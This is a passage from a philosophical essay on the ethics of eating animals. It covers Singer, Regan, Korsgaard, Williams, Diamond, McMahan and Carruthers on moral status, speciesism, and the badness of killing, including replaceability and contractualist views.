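None of these arguments shows that killing or hurting pigs for food is wrong. Kant, for example, believed in objective moral requirements but thought people owe animals nothing directly. A realist also needs a moral principle to reach a conclusion about pigs, and the best-known one comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975).

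Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests requires people to give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. It doesn't require them to treat everyone alike, so denying pigs the vote does them no wrong, because they have no interest in voting. A slap that would hurt a baby may hardly trouble a horse, but Singer thinks that if a harder blow caused the horse as much pain, that pain would count as much as the baby's. Giving it less weight because of the horse's species would be speciesism, which Singer compares to racism. On this principle, the city shopper's small gain in pleasure from pork would have to outweigh everything the pig went through, counted as if a human had gone through it.

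Many people accept that animals matter but think that humans matter more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes theories that give human interests priority because humans have rationality, autonomy and self-consciousness. The argument from species overlap challenges all such theories:

1. Any capacity that all humans have, such as the capacity to feel pain, some animals share.
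2. Any capacity that all animals lack, such as the ability to reason about right and wrong, some humans lack too. Newborn babies lack it, and so do some people with profound intellectual disabilities.
3. Therefore, no capacity gives every human a higher moral standing than every animal.

A person who accepts this can raise her view of animals or lower her view of some humans, and nearly everyone refuses to do the second. According to the National Humanities Center (2011), the American philosopher Tom Regan used a version of the argument to shift the burden of proof. Many adult mammals have minds at least as sophisticated as those of humans with severe mental impairments, so people who would exploit the animals but not the humans owe an explanation.

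The main reply is that an individual's moral standing depends on the kind of being it is. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that humans are the kind of being that can make moral claims and respond to them, and that a baby or a disabled person shares in the rights of that kind, while a pig, however clever, does not. This fits the common thought that a human who can never speak has suffered a misfortune, while a pig that can't speak has not. But people don't usually treat individuals according to what is typical of their kind. Nobody would let a blind man drive on the grounds that most humans can see. Pigs and humans also both belong to the kind "sentient animal", so a defender of the reply has to explain why species is the kind that matters. And even if being human confers special rights, it is not obvious why a human's burn should matter more than a pig's.

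Some philosophers keep the ordinary view without a theory to explain it. *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status* defends the belief that people with profound intellectual disabilities have the same moral status as other humans and a higher one than any animal. It concedes in its opening pages that the most satisfying theory of moral status implies otherwise, and that there is no satisfying alternative. Realists can't object to this method if they rely on being more certain that a cruel act is wrong than that a theory is true. But they can separate the two parts of the belief. It is about as certain as anything in morality that disabled people have equal status with other humans, but less certain that they have a higher status than every animal, which humans also have a much clearer interest in believing.

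### Regan on considered judgements

Singer treats the overlap between species as a reason to count interests equally, while Regan uses it to argue that animals have rights. Warren replied to Regan in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position* that most animals have weaker rights than persons do, so people may sometimes override them for reasons that would not justify overriding a person's rights. Regan and Singer also disagree about killing, but both think the question has a correct answer that reasoning can find.

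Regan begins the fourth chapter of *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) with some ways not to answer moral questions. Reporting a preference or a feeling doesn't answer them. Thinking that an act is right doesn't make it right, which rules out the simplest individual relativism. Statistics don't help either, since a survey showing that most people approve of bullfighting doesn't establish whether they are correct.

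He then describes an ideal moral judgement, made by someone who is clear about the concepts involved, fully informed, rational, impartial and calm, and who applies a valid moral principle. Nobody fully manages this, but people can make an honest effort to think clearly, get the facts, reason well, put bias aside and calm down. Regan calls the moral beliefs that survive this effort considered beliefs, and uses them to test principles. A good principle must also be consistent, precise enough to guide action and broad enough to cover many cases.

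Regan argues that cultural relativism fails the test of consistency, because it makes an act both right and wrong when societies disagree about it. Relativists can reply, as they usually do, that each verdict holds only relative to a particular society's standards. Regan's remarks about statistics are more damaging, because they show how strange it is to settle a question about a dog by finding out what people think. But a committed relativist will say that moral truth simply is a matter of what people think, and Regan's tests don't prove otherwise. Street could accept most of those tests as rules for working out what a person's own values imply.

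In an essay with the same title as the book, Regan says he believes his main conclusions are true because the best arguments support them, and that animal rights has "reason, not just emotion, on its side". The arguments still depend on considered beliefs, such as the belief that torturing an animal wrongs the animal itself and not merely the people it upsets. Almost anyone who tried to be calm and impartial would still hold that belief. It is less clear that they would all agree about whether killing an animal painlessly wrongs it.

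### Singer's change of mind

When Singer wrote *Animal Liberation*, he was not a realist. He followed his teacher R. M. Hare, whose theory, universal prescriptivism, treats moral judgements as prescriptions that a speaker must be willing to apply to every relevantly similar case. Someone who says it is all right to keep pigs in crates must be willing to prescribe the same if he were the one in the crate, with a pig's experiences. Southan (2017), in *Peter Singer, R.M. Hare, and the Trouble With Logical Consistency*, observes that Singer's arguments for animals often appeal to consistency in this way. For example, people who condemn racism accept a principle that seems to rule out speciesism too.

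Huemer argues in *Singer's Unstable Metaethics* that this theory suited Singer's conclusions badly. If moral judgements express feelings or desires, someone who says that animals deserve equal consideration should care as much about animals as about people, and Huemer doubts that even Singer did. He also asks why anyone who lacked Singer's unusual preferences should adopt them. One reader replied to the post that people also have attitudes to their own feelings, so someone can wish she cared more about pigs and act accordingly. This answers Huemer's first objection, but not his question about why other people should adopt the same preferences.

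Singer came to think that Hare's theory had a related fault. In *Mapping morality* (2022), an interview with the Institute of Art and Ideas, he says that for Hare reason could guide only people who used moral language. An amoralist, who makes no moral judgements, would have no reason except self-interest not to punch a stranger in the face. Singer tried for years to avoid this conclusion and failed, until an early draft of Parfit's *On What Matters* persuaded him that objectivism was a workable alternative. He takes objectivism to mean that moral judgements can be true or false and that all rational beings would in principle agree about them. *The point of view of the universe* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2014) defends both objectivism and hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Its title comes from the Victorian philosopher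 Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe.

Singer had given up his theory of what moral judgements are, and he now thought people should aim to increase pleasure rather than satisfy preferences, yet his conclusions about animals barely changed. He still held that people should give equal weight to equal suffering and that factory farming is indefensible. His criticism of a shopper who condemns cruelty but buys factory-farmed pork is the same as before, and so is the evidence about pigs, so objectivism doesn't make the criticism any more persuasive to her.

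Singer's change of view matters in arguments with people who never accepted the starting point. On his earlier view, he could not say that an amoral pig farmer had any reason to stop, unless stopping served the farmer's interests. He can now say that the pigs' suffering gives the farmer a reason to stop, whether or not the farmer cares about it. In a newspaper column about climate change and other duties, Singer (2011) said that Parfit's work lets people defend, as objective truths, conclusions they had already reached.

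An objectivist has to allow that equal consideration might be false even if he and everyone he knows can live by it consistently, so he needs some reason to think it true. Singer appeals to rational intuition, but he has long distrusted many intuitions because of how people came to have them. In the same interview, he explains that he rejects some and keeps others, such as the judgement that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. A diner who finds it self-evident that human pain matters more than a pig's can offer her intuition as evidence too, and Singer has to show why hers should be distrusted and his should not.

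## Whether values depend on a human point of view

Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" suggests a viewpoint from which someone could weigh a pig's pain against a person's. Three philosophers deny that such a viewpoint exists, but they reach very different conclusions about animals. Christine Korsgaard thinks people must treat animals as ends in themselves and not kill them for food. Bernard Williams defended favouring human beings. Cora Diamond, a vegetarian, thinks arguments about eating animals have to start from what people already do with them, such as naming some and eating others.

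### Good for someone

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that nothing is good unless it is good for some creature, and nothing is important unless it is important to someone. She calls value "tethered" in this sense. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she uses this idea against the claim that humans simply matter more than animals. She asks to whom they matter more. Humans may matter more to humans, but to show that they matter more absolutely, one would have to show that human good matters more than a pig's own good even from the pig's point of view. Korsgaard thinks only a belief that the whole world strives towards human good could make this remotely plausible.

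Korsgaard thinks that something good for one creature could also be good from everyone's point of view, and that this is all anyone should want from absolute value, even though tethered value sounds like relativism. She also thinks that value doesn't depend on a human point of view. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, follows Aristotle in holding that an organism's function is to survive and reproduce. Rain is good for a plant much as a whetstone is good for a knife, because each helps the thing function. Animals are conscious and pursue what is good for them, so Korsgaard thinks that things worth pursuing for their own sake came into the world when animals evolved.

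She still has to show that what is good for a pig gives a person any reason to act. For this she adapts an argument of Kant's, which she sets out briefly in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who acts for a reason must regard her goal as good absolutely, meaning that any rational being ought to respect her pursuit of it, so long as she wrongs nobody.
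2. She makes this claim for many things, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, simply because they are good for her or for someone she cares about.
3. She therefore treats the fact that something is good for a creature as a ground for making claims on others.
4. Things can be good or bad for pigs too.
5. Consistency therefore requires her to treat a pig's good as a ground for claims on her.

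Kant denied that animals are ends in themselves, because they cannot make moral laws. Korsgaard replies that people make two claims when they act. They claim the authority to make laws for themselves and others, which pigs cannot do. They also claim that their own good should count, and they share the basis of that claim with pigs. She concludes, as Marks did when he was a Kantian, that duties to animals need not be mutual.

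If the argument works, the duty binds everyone who acts for reasons, even if there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. The duty comes from a commitment that people make whenever they choose something, so they can't escape it by wanting different things. This makes Korsgaard an objectivist but not a realist. On Street's theory, the diner who has never cared about pigs is consistent. Korsgaard would say that the diner contradicts herself when she asks a neighbour to turn down his music because it hurts her ears, then orders pork without considering the pig's pain.

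### What a rabbit loses

Many people who condemn factory farms think it is fine to kill an animal painlessly. Korsgaard disagrees because she thinks an animal's good consists in functioning well, which is essentially the same as its life. In a review of her book in The New York Review of Books, Nagel quotes her point that a rabbit's life may matter less to the rabbit than a person's life matters to that person. She adds that nothing outside that life, except perhaps her young, can matter to the rabbit at all.

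A utilitarian might say that nothing is lost if a farmer kills a pig painlessly and replaces it with another just as happy. Korsgaard answers that the first pig loses everything and gains nothing from the second pig's happiness. Some philosophers reply that animals live from moment to moment and so have no continuing life to lose. But many animals learn and remember, and a dog that has been beaten responds to the world differently from one that has been loved. Korsgaard grants that death may be worse for humans, who have plans, but thinks this doesn't entitle them to sacrifice an animal's good for their own. She concludes that people should not experiment on animals or eat them, even if they come from humane farms.

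Tethered value also has odd consequences. A review with the same title as the book, *Fellow Creatures*, imagines a world inhabited by a single blob-fish. Korsgaard has to say that our world is better for its creatures, that the other is better for the blob-fish, and that neither world is better than the other. She also thinks people can't add up the goods of different creatures. If a farmer can free either one pig or a thousand others from a fire, most people would say that freeing the thousand has the better result. Korsgaard can't say this in any straightforward way, because the thousand deaths don't add up to something worse for any creature.

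### Seeing the point of someone else's aim

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees that people should change how they treat farm animals but thinks Korsgaard's argument fails at its first step. In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), he distinguishes two things that "good from everyone's point of view" could mean. Someone who acts for a reason may assume that others could see why her goal makes sense for anyone in her situation, but it doesn't follow that they have any reason to help her reach it. He imagines two people who each plan to steal the other's poorly guarded belongings. Each can see the sense in the other's plan, but neither has any reason to cooperate. Similarly, the diner can understand why a pig struggles at the slaughterhouse, and know that she would struggle too, without seeing a reason to let it go.

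Korsgaard has offered more ambitious arguments that would fill this gap. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that reasons are public by nature, so people cannot treat their reasons as purely their own. In a 2011 essay, she argued that people who demand respect for their own good are valuing their animal nature, which commits them to valuing it in other animals. Godfrey-Smith doubts that ordinary choices involve anything like this.

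Street has a related doubt. She imagines an intelligent, ant-like creature that cares only about its queen and colony and regards itself as a mere tool. If such a creature is possible, valuing something does not require valuing oneself. Korsgaard could answer that the creature still pursues things because they are good for someone, namely the queen. But the creature might not think anyone outside the colony has a reason to care about the queen.

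Korsgaard's argument is more convincing if it starts from the demands people make on one another. A thief who simply takes things may make no demands, but nearly everyone complains when somebody hurts them, and a complaint implies that the other person had a reason to stop. The diner could say that she is entitled to complain because she belongs to a community of people who can all complain to one another. Korsgaard finds this arbitrary, since the diner is complaining about pain, which she feels as an animal. That is a good answer about pain but a weaker one about death, because someone who objects to being killed might well mention her plans.

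Nagel accepts Korsgaard's extension of Kant's argument to animals, but he describes two ways to resist her conclusion. The first is to reject absolute value and base morality on mutual interest and whatever sympathy people feel. Korsgaard objects that powerful beings who had nothing to fear from us and felt no sympathy for us could then enslave us without doing wrong. Nagel notes that some people may accept this. The second is to grant that humans are no more important than animals, but claim that people may favour their own kind, as they favour their families. Korsgaard considers whether this might justify killing rats that spread plague. Nagel thinks that even if it does, it falls far short of justifying the routine killing of animals for the pleasure of eating them.

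### The human prejudice

The British philosopher Williams defended favouring humans in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice", published after his death in 2003. In a summary for the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that philosophers who compare this attitude to racism are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends Williams's argument. Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view, so human beings cannot matter more from one. But he thought that most people who favour humans don't believe they do. Human beings matter more *to us*, in his view, and "it's a human being" is already a reason for us to help someone. Critics such as Singer want to replace this reason with another, such as the capacity to suffer. Williams asked why that capacity should matter. If it matters because people care about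 it, they also care about being human. If it is supposed to matter regardless of what anyone cares about, then the critic is the one appealing to a cosmic point of view.

Some philosophers imagine an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally, so that they need not appeal to the point of view of the cosmos. Williams replied that such an observer would endure an unbearable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that the observer would feel everyone's happiness too. Grau answers that no sane and decent person who felt all that pain would find the pleasure much consolation. This may well be true, but people who could not bear to feel everyone's pain can still try to be fair, just as a judge can try to be fair to the victims of crimes she could not bear to live through.

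Savulescu also objects that people can base their concern on the badness of suffering, which gives them a reason to relieve it whether or not they care. Williams denied that such reasons exist. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motives. Grau adds that if some reasons are independent of anyone's motives, one of them might be a reason to favour humans. So Savulescu needs a separate argument that suffering provides such reasons and being human does not. On the other side, Hettinger asks in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* whether partiality always needs a justification because it departs from equal treatment.

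Williams thought human life already gives people reasons to extend their sympathies to other creatures. But he didn't think people could care equally about all the suffering in the world and remain sane.

### Which side are you on?

Williams imagined the arrival of aliens who are wiser and more benevolent than we are. After studying human history, they conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. Williams suspected that someone who rejects favouring humans would have to help the aliens or explain why resisting them is not just another selfish prejudice. He thought the only question left for everyone else would be which side they were on.

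*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, argues that truly moral aliens would not experiment on humans, because humans are moral agents too. It applies Williams's question only to malevolent aliens. This makes the case much easier than Williams intended, since one can oppose malevolent invaders without any special loyalty to humans. Williams's aliens mean well, and their reasons for removing us might be good by any impartial standard.

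Singer replied that people ask "which side are you on?" in wars and racial conflicts to make any doubt look like treason, and that the right answer is "the side that does what is right". He thought people should overcome their loyalty to the species if removing humans really were the only way to prevent far greater misery. Many readers will find this harder to accept than his views on pigs. But people could also resist the aliens because they want to live, just as a pig resists a butcher, and this doesn't require them to think that pigs matter less.

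Savulescu argues that Williams's reasoning would also excuse racism. Williams pointed out that racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who favour humans seldom offer any further reason. Savulescu answers that a racist could drop the false claims and just say "they are not my people". Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and never said the difference proves that favouring humans is no prejudice. This is a fair reading, but it does not answer Savulescu's objection. A racist who appeals only to loyalty makes no factual mistake, so avoiding factual mistakes cannot be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable. Williams would need to judge some loyalties decent and others vile. He can do that from within human ethical life, but a vegetarian can also judge from within it that loyalty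 to the species is too narrow.

In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former doctoral supervisor, McMahan makes a more limited objection, but one that does more to weaken the case for eating meat. A mother has a stronger reason to save her own child than to save a stranger's, but her reason not to kill the stranger's child is no weaker for that. Loyalty to humans might therefore justify carrying a person out of a burning barn before a pig, but it would not justify killing the pig for dinner. McMahan also thinks that belonging to the same species is a very slight tie, comparable to belonging to the same race, though people can reject this claim and still accept his point about the mother.

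### Relative to a species

Williams claimed that human ethical judgements come from a human outlook, but that doesn't make them judgements about human standards. Someone who says "it is wrong to torture a dog" is talking about the dog. Williams also said nothing to suggest that the aliens' plan would become right if the aliens endorsed it. His view therefore doesn't imply that morality is relative to a species, with one set of truths for humans and another for the aliens. He defended a limited relativism about distant societies elsewhere, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

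Williams's view still leaves something close to relativism, because it offers no standpoint from which to settle who is right when humans and aliens each reason well from motives the other lacks. This matters little to the dispute about the dog in Kohima, because the campaigner and the butcher are both human. The butcher can't settle the dispute by appealing to the human point of view, since the campaigner also reasons from a human point of view and has reached the opposite conclusion.

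### Pets, livestock and fellow creatures

Diamond's essay "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978) begins with the fact that people do not eat their dead. They don't eat a man killed by lightning, even if his flesh would be good and eating him would cause him no pain and frustrate none of his interests. Diamond thinks Singer and Regan cannot explain this, because they ask only which capacities a creature has and what interests or rights follow. By Singer's argument, a vegetarian should be willing to eat a lamb that a car has just hit.

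According to Diamond, a person is not something to eat, and people learn this partly by sitting at a table where animals are served as food. Similarly, people give a pet a name, let it into the house and talk to it, and not eating it is part of what makes it a pet. They don't first notice some property of the animal and then infer that they shouldn't eat it.

McMahan accepts that these customs are hard to justify by looking at individual capacities alone. Grau reports that McMahan asks whether this difficulty counts against the approach or against the customs. People might have no good reason not to eat the dead, but few would give up the custom if they discovered this, which suggests that Diamond is right about how they think.

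If practices determine what an animal is to people, Diamond's view may look like cultural relativism. The dogs that the Nagaland wholesalers gave up had been stock for the meat trade, and many soon became family pets, though their capacity to suffer hadn't changed. If only the new practice makes it wrong to eat them, it seems that nobody could have criticised the old one.

Diamond thinks criticism is possible because people have more than one way of regarding animals. One way is to see an animal as a fellow creature, a mortal being with a life of its own, whose company they might seek. Even a hunter may see his quarry this way when he gives it a sporting chance. A vegetarian can appeal to this response and ask how it fits with keeping animals in crates or killing them on a slaughter line. This appeal will mean little to someone who has never responded to any animal this way, but Diamond thinks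 a list of the animal's capacities would not persuade such a person either.

*Pets, Patients and Practical Reasoning* (Linder, 2026) examines the same problem through a vet who meets three rabbits in a day. One is her daughter's pet, one is a patient, and one is eating her vegetables. Philosophers whom Linder calls moral individualists, including Rachels, think that only a creature's own characteristics determine how people may treat it, so similar rabbits deserve similar consideration. Defenders of practice-based approaches think that "pet", "patient" and "pest" also matter morally. Linder's middle position is that these conceptions do not settle which treatment is justified, but people need them to make sense of their own actions. The vet, for example, could not understand her work as her own if she never saw animals as patients. By examining how she sees each rabbit, she may learn something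 about herself that comparing their nervous systems would not reveal.

This avoids relativism, because Linder thinks it is compatible with giving all animals equal consideration. But it also gives up much of what made practice-based approaches distinctive, since a moral individualist could agree that the vet needs the idea of a patient to understand her job. An earlier chapter by Linder and Herwig Grimm argues that philosophers in Diamond's tradition need empirical data. This is good advice for anyone who writes about what "we" do with animals, since the people Diamond calls "we" don't eat dogs but many people in Nagaland do.

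The American philosopher Alice Crary offers more support to critics of a practice. In *Inside Ethics* (2016), she argues that humans and animals have moral characteristics that people can discover by looking, and that these are as objective as anything in science. According to a symposium on the book in Syndicate, she reasons that a researcher cannot tell whether a dog is jealous just by recording its movements. To see that a dog leaping about when its owner rewards it with a treat isn't jealous, the researcher needs some idea of what matters in a dog's life. Crary thinks this idea is already an ethical one, so nobody can fully understand an animal's behaviour from a morally neutral position.

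If Crary is right, people can criticise a practice for hiding what animals are like. A farm manager who describes a sow only as a production unit leaves out that she is trying to build a nest on bare concrete. That omission is a mistake about the sow, even if it is customary in the industry. In the symposium, Avner Baz broadly agrees with Crary but doubts that "moral characteristics" can be discoverable in a sense that makes her thesis both plausible and as important as she thinks. Anne-Marie Søndergaard Christensen objects that Crary moves too quickly from seeing the point of an animal's action to knowing what matters in its life, and from there to ethics.

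Christensen's objection is especially serious where people already know the animals well. A pig farmer may see exactly what a sow is trying to do and know better than any philosopher what matters to her. Crary still needs to explain why what matters to the sow should matter to the farmer. Godfrey-Smith thought Korsgaard had failed to explain the same thing. Crary's approach works better against practices that depend on people not looking at the animals, such as large-scale pig farming, where most customers don't look.

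## What objective standards say about killing animals

Even if objectivists are right that torturing a dog is wrong for anyone, anywhere, killing a pig painlessly might not be wrong. As Carruthers notes in *Moral Argument and Moral Theory*, most people think that killing an animal needs a good reason, but they accept reasons as different as sport, the taste of meat, protecting crops and saving a human life. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths disagree about killing nearly as much, because they have different accounts of what, if anything, makes it bad.

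An example with invented numbers makes these accounts easier to compare. A farmer gives a pig a good life and kills it painlessly at six months, when it would otherwise have had ten more good years. Each good year counts as one unit of good, although nobody can measure a pig's happiness this precisely. McMahan (2015) points out in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* that pigs can live about fifteen years, but in practice farmers usually kill them at about six months because it is wasteful to keep feeding an animal that has reached full size.

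### The years the pig loses

According to the deprivation account, death is bad for an individual because it takes away good life the individual would otherwise have had. The pig in the example loses ten good years, so its loss is ten units, even though it feels nothing. A woman who dies in her sleep suffers the same kind of loss, but hers is normally much larger because she has more years ahead of her and more to enjoy in them.

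In *The moral significance of animal pain and animal death* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues against what she calls the "Surprising Claim", the view that an animal's pain matters a great deal and its life hardly at all. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, argues against the extreme version, on which an animal's future counts for nothing. People put their dogs through painful surgery so that the dogs can have more good years. If those years had no value, it would be better to kill every dog painlessly before it could suffer. Hardly anyone believes that, so the good years must count for something.

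On the deprivation account, the badness of a death depends only on how much good life it removes. This also implies that the worst time to die is immediately after beginning to exist, which is hard to accept. McMahan observes that if people begin to exist at conception, the account implies that the death of a fertilised egg is a greater misfortune than the death of a twenty-year-old.

### A discount for weak connections

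According to McMahan's alternative, the time-relative interest account, the badness of a death depends on how much good life the individual loses and how closely its mind, at the time of death, is connected to the later self who would have enjoyed that life. A twenty-year-old has many such connections, including memories, plans and hopes, while a fertilised egg has none. McMahan thinks most animals live largely in the present, so their losses count for less.

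If the pig's connections are weak enough that each future year counts for only a fifth of its full value, its loss is two units instead of ten. A flat discount is a simplification, because connections usually weaken with time, and the pig's next month should be discounted less than its ninth year. Pain that the pig feels now isn't discounted at all, so the account can explain why hurting a pig might be worse than killing it, without treating the pig's life as worthless.

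A discounted loss can still be large compared with what people gain. McMahan imagines an animal that provides one meal each for twenty diners. They could have eaten plants, so the only human interest at stake is the extra pleasure of eating meat. A pig can provide far more than twenty meals. Suppose it provides 400, and the extra pleasure from each is worth half of what a pig gets from one of its own meals. The diners' gain then equals 200 pig meals. A pig that eats twice a day eats 7,300 meals in ten years, and the discount reduces these to 1,460. The diners' gain would exceed the pig's loss only if the pig's future counted for less than about three per cent of its full value. McMahan thinks chickens are less connected to their futures than pigs are, but a chicken also provides only a few meals.

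The account has trouble with a case that McMahan describes. A vet can save a dying animal, which will then have a few days of moderate happiness, five years of feeling neither good nor bad, and finally some weeks of intense suffering. If the account heavily discounts the distant suffering but not the immediate happiness, it implies that the vet should save the animal, which seems cruel. Elizabeth Harman makes a similar objection with a horse called Tommy. Surgery would give Tommy two weeks of pain and then fifteen healthy years. Without it, he would have five comfortable years and then months of worse pain. McMahan has a good answer about Tommy. The horse will be alive later whichever option the vet chooses, so his strong future interest in avoiding the worse pain counts in full.

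That answer doesn't cover the dying animal, which has later interests only if the vet saves it. McMahan therefore adds a principle about creating new lives. The misery a life would contain is a reason not to create it, but the happiness it would contain is only a weaker reason to create it, or no reason at all. He thinks keeping an unconnected animal alive is much like creating a new one, so its future misery counts in full. This gives the right result, but the account now depends on this principle, and McMahan had written in 2008 that he knew of no satisfactory explanation for it.

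### Replacing the pig

In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) traces a defence of eating meat, which he calls the replaceability argument, to the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". If nobody ate pork, farmers would not breed pigs. A farmer who kills one happy pig makes room for another, and perhaps the second pig's life makes up for the first pig's death.

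The argument has most force for total utilitarians, who want the world to contain as much good as possible, regardless of whose life contains it. If the farmer spares the first pig, its life contains 10.5 units of good, counting the six months before the decision. If he kills it and gives its pen to a second pig that lives ten good years, the total is again 10.5. A real farmer would kill the second pig at six months too, but twenty replacements living six months each would fill the same ten years.

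| Account | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | The pig loses 10 good years | Loss of 10 |
| Time-relative interests | Each lost year counts for a fifth | Loss of 2 |
| Total utilitarianism | The farmer spares the pig | Total of 10.5 |
| Total utilitarianism | He kills it and doesn't replace it | Total of 0.5 |
| Total utilitarianism | He replaces it once and kills the second pig at six months | Total of 1 |
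| Total utilitarianism | He replaces it twenty times, killing each pig at six months | Total of 10.5 |

If the diners enjoy pork more than they would have enjoyed beans, the twenty-one short lives together produce more good than the one long life. A total utilitarian can agree that each pig would have been better off if the farmer had spared it. But the pen holds only one pig at a time, so sparing any of them would have kept the next one from existing.

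Singer gives several reasons for doubting that this justifies eating meat. It doesn't cover factory farms, where he thinks life is more of a burden than a benefit to the animals. It also seems to imply that people should make way for a much larger number of small, happy animals, such as mice. A defender could say that creating happy people matters more than creating happy mice, but most farmland can support more people if they grow plants on it than if they raise animals.

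Singer's strongest example is an imagined organ bank, where parents can have a clone made of each newborn child, genetically altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until doctors painlessly kill them and use their organs to save the people they were cloned from. The clones would never have existed without the demand for organs. Someone who accepts the pig farm but rejects the organ bank needs to point to a difference other than species.

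Utilitarians can avoid the conclusion that animals are replaceable by counting only individuals who already exist or will exist whatever they decide. Singer thinks this leaves too much out, and uses a case from Parfit to show why. A woman knows that if she conceives now, her child will have a significant disability but a life worth living, and that if she waits three months, she will have a different child without the disability. If she doesn't wait, she hasn't harmed her child, who could not have existed otherwise, yet she seems to have acted wrongly. Singer concludes that the good a merely possible child would have enjoyed must count.

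McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, replies that the same number of children exist whatever this woman does, whereas replacing a pig means creating an individual in addition to one who already exists. Someone might save a twenty-year-old who will live to eighty, or create a new person who will live to sixty. Each choice adds sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong. This is a good objection to Singer's use of the case, and it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that a new pig can make up for a dead one, though it doesn't refute total utilitarianism.

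In 2011 Singer tried to show that people are not replaceable even if some animals are. People want to go on living, and he argued that creating and satisfying a new desire doesn't make up for frustrating an old one, just as nobody makes herself thirsty because there is plenty of water. McMahan objects that if satisfying a desire only makes up for having created it, satisfied desires can never make a life good. Singer had seen this problem and added a second kind of value, such as happiness, that doesn't depend on desires. But if enough happiness can outweigh a person's frustrated desires, then enough new happy people could outweigh one person's desire to live. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, accepts that combining the two kinds of value creates difficulties for his view.

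His later move to hedonistic utilitarianism doesn't protect people from replacement if he still adds up happiness across everyone who might exist. McMahan protects them with a moral constraint against killing, which is strongest for beings with the mental capacities of persons. He still thinks some animals are replaceable, but only when the reason to create the new animal outweighs the old one's interest in living. He also thinks a reason to create a happy life is weaker than a reason to satisfy an existing interest of the same size. Korsgaard, who denies that anyone can add up the goods of different creatures, rejects replacement altogether.

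### Subjects of a life

Regan rejects it too, because he thinks pigs have rights. He calls an animal a subject of a life if it has beliefs, desires, memory and some sense of its own future, and if its life can go well or badly for it apart from its usefulness to others. He holds that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, that nobody may treat them as resources, and that the total benefit to others cannot justify deliberately harming one of them. For Regan, it therefore makes no difference whether the pig provides 20 meals or 400, or how many happy pigs come after it.

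The size of the pig's loss still matters to Regan. *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience* (2016) explains that he thinks death harms a subject of a life by depriving it of the rest of that life, whether or not it suffers. Regan believes suffering and deprivation make the wrong worse, but he thinks the fundamental wrong is the whole system of using animals as resources, so a kinder farm would not put it right.

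Regan's clearest examples of subjects of a life are mentally normal mammals at least a year old. Most pigs die before that age, though he favoured giving younger animals the benefit of the doubt.

McMahan doubts that animals have the same right to life as people. Suppose surgeons could save two five-year-old children by painlessly killing a chimpanzee and transplanting its organs. McMahan thinks most people, including most ethical vegetarians, would allow this, though almost nobody would allow killing a third child for the same purpose. Regan would have to condemn both operations. McMahan's example shows that few people accept Regan's theory in full. It is weaker evidence that the theory is false, because in the same article McMahan calls human intuitions about the moral status of animals almost wholly unreliable, on the grounds that self-interest and irrational religious belief distort them.

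### A contract that leaves animals out

Carruthers reaches the opposite conclusion from Regan. In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay with the same title as his book, he assumes that most animals have beliefs and desires, can suffer, and have experiences that feel much like ours. He still thinks that no animal has moral standing.

Carruthers's reason is contractualism, the theory that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on under suitable conditions. In John Rawls's version, the agents choose rules for their own benefit without knowing their place in society. In T. M. Scanlon's version, they know who they are and look for rules that nobody who wanted agreement could reasonably reject. A rational agent in Carruthers's sense can follow universal rules and think about what would happen if most people followed them. Pigs can't do this, so they take no part in choosing the rules,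 and the agents don't need to protect pigs to protect themselves.

Regan proposed that Rawls's agents should also be ignorant of their species, which would give them a reason to protect pigs in case they turned out to be pigs. *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of Carruthers's book, answers that this would spoil the theory's explanation of morality as something human beings construct to live together. Like animals, babies and senile people can't help choose the rules, but Carruthers thinks the agents would protect them. People care about their children and parents as deeply as they care about anything, so a society that gave these relatives no rights would be unstable. He thinks attachment to pets is weaker and may not exist in every culture.

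This would seem to permit torturing animals. Carruthers replies with the example of Astrid, a rich woman who leaves Earth forever in a private rocket with only a cat for company. Out of boredom, she ties the cat to the wall and uses it as a dartboard. Nobody else will ever know, but Carruthers agrees that she acts wrongly, because her act shows that she is cruel. Cruelty is a vice, in his view, because cruel people are likely to be cruel to other people. A farmer who kills a contented pig painlessly need not be cruel, so contractualism gives no obvious reason to condemn him.

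Carruthers also thinks that the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people depends on culture. In a society where people keep no pets and don't use animals to teach children about kindness, someone might strangle a dog slowly, causing it agony, because he thinks this improves the meat. According to Carruthers, this man would not be showing cruelty, although a Westerner who did the same would be. So even under an objectivist theory, the verdict on the same treatment of a dog can differ from place to place.

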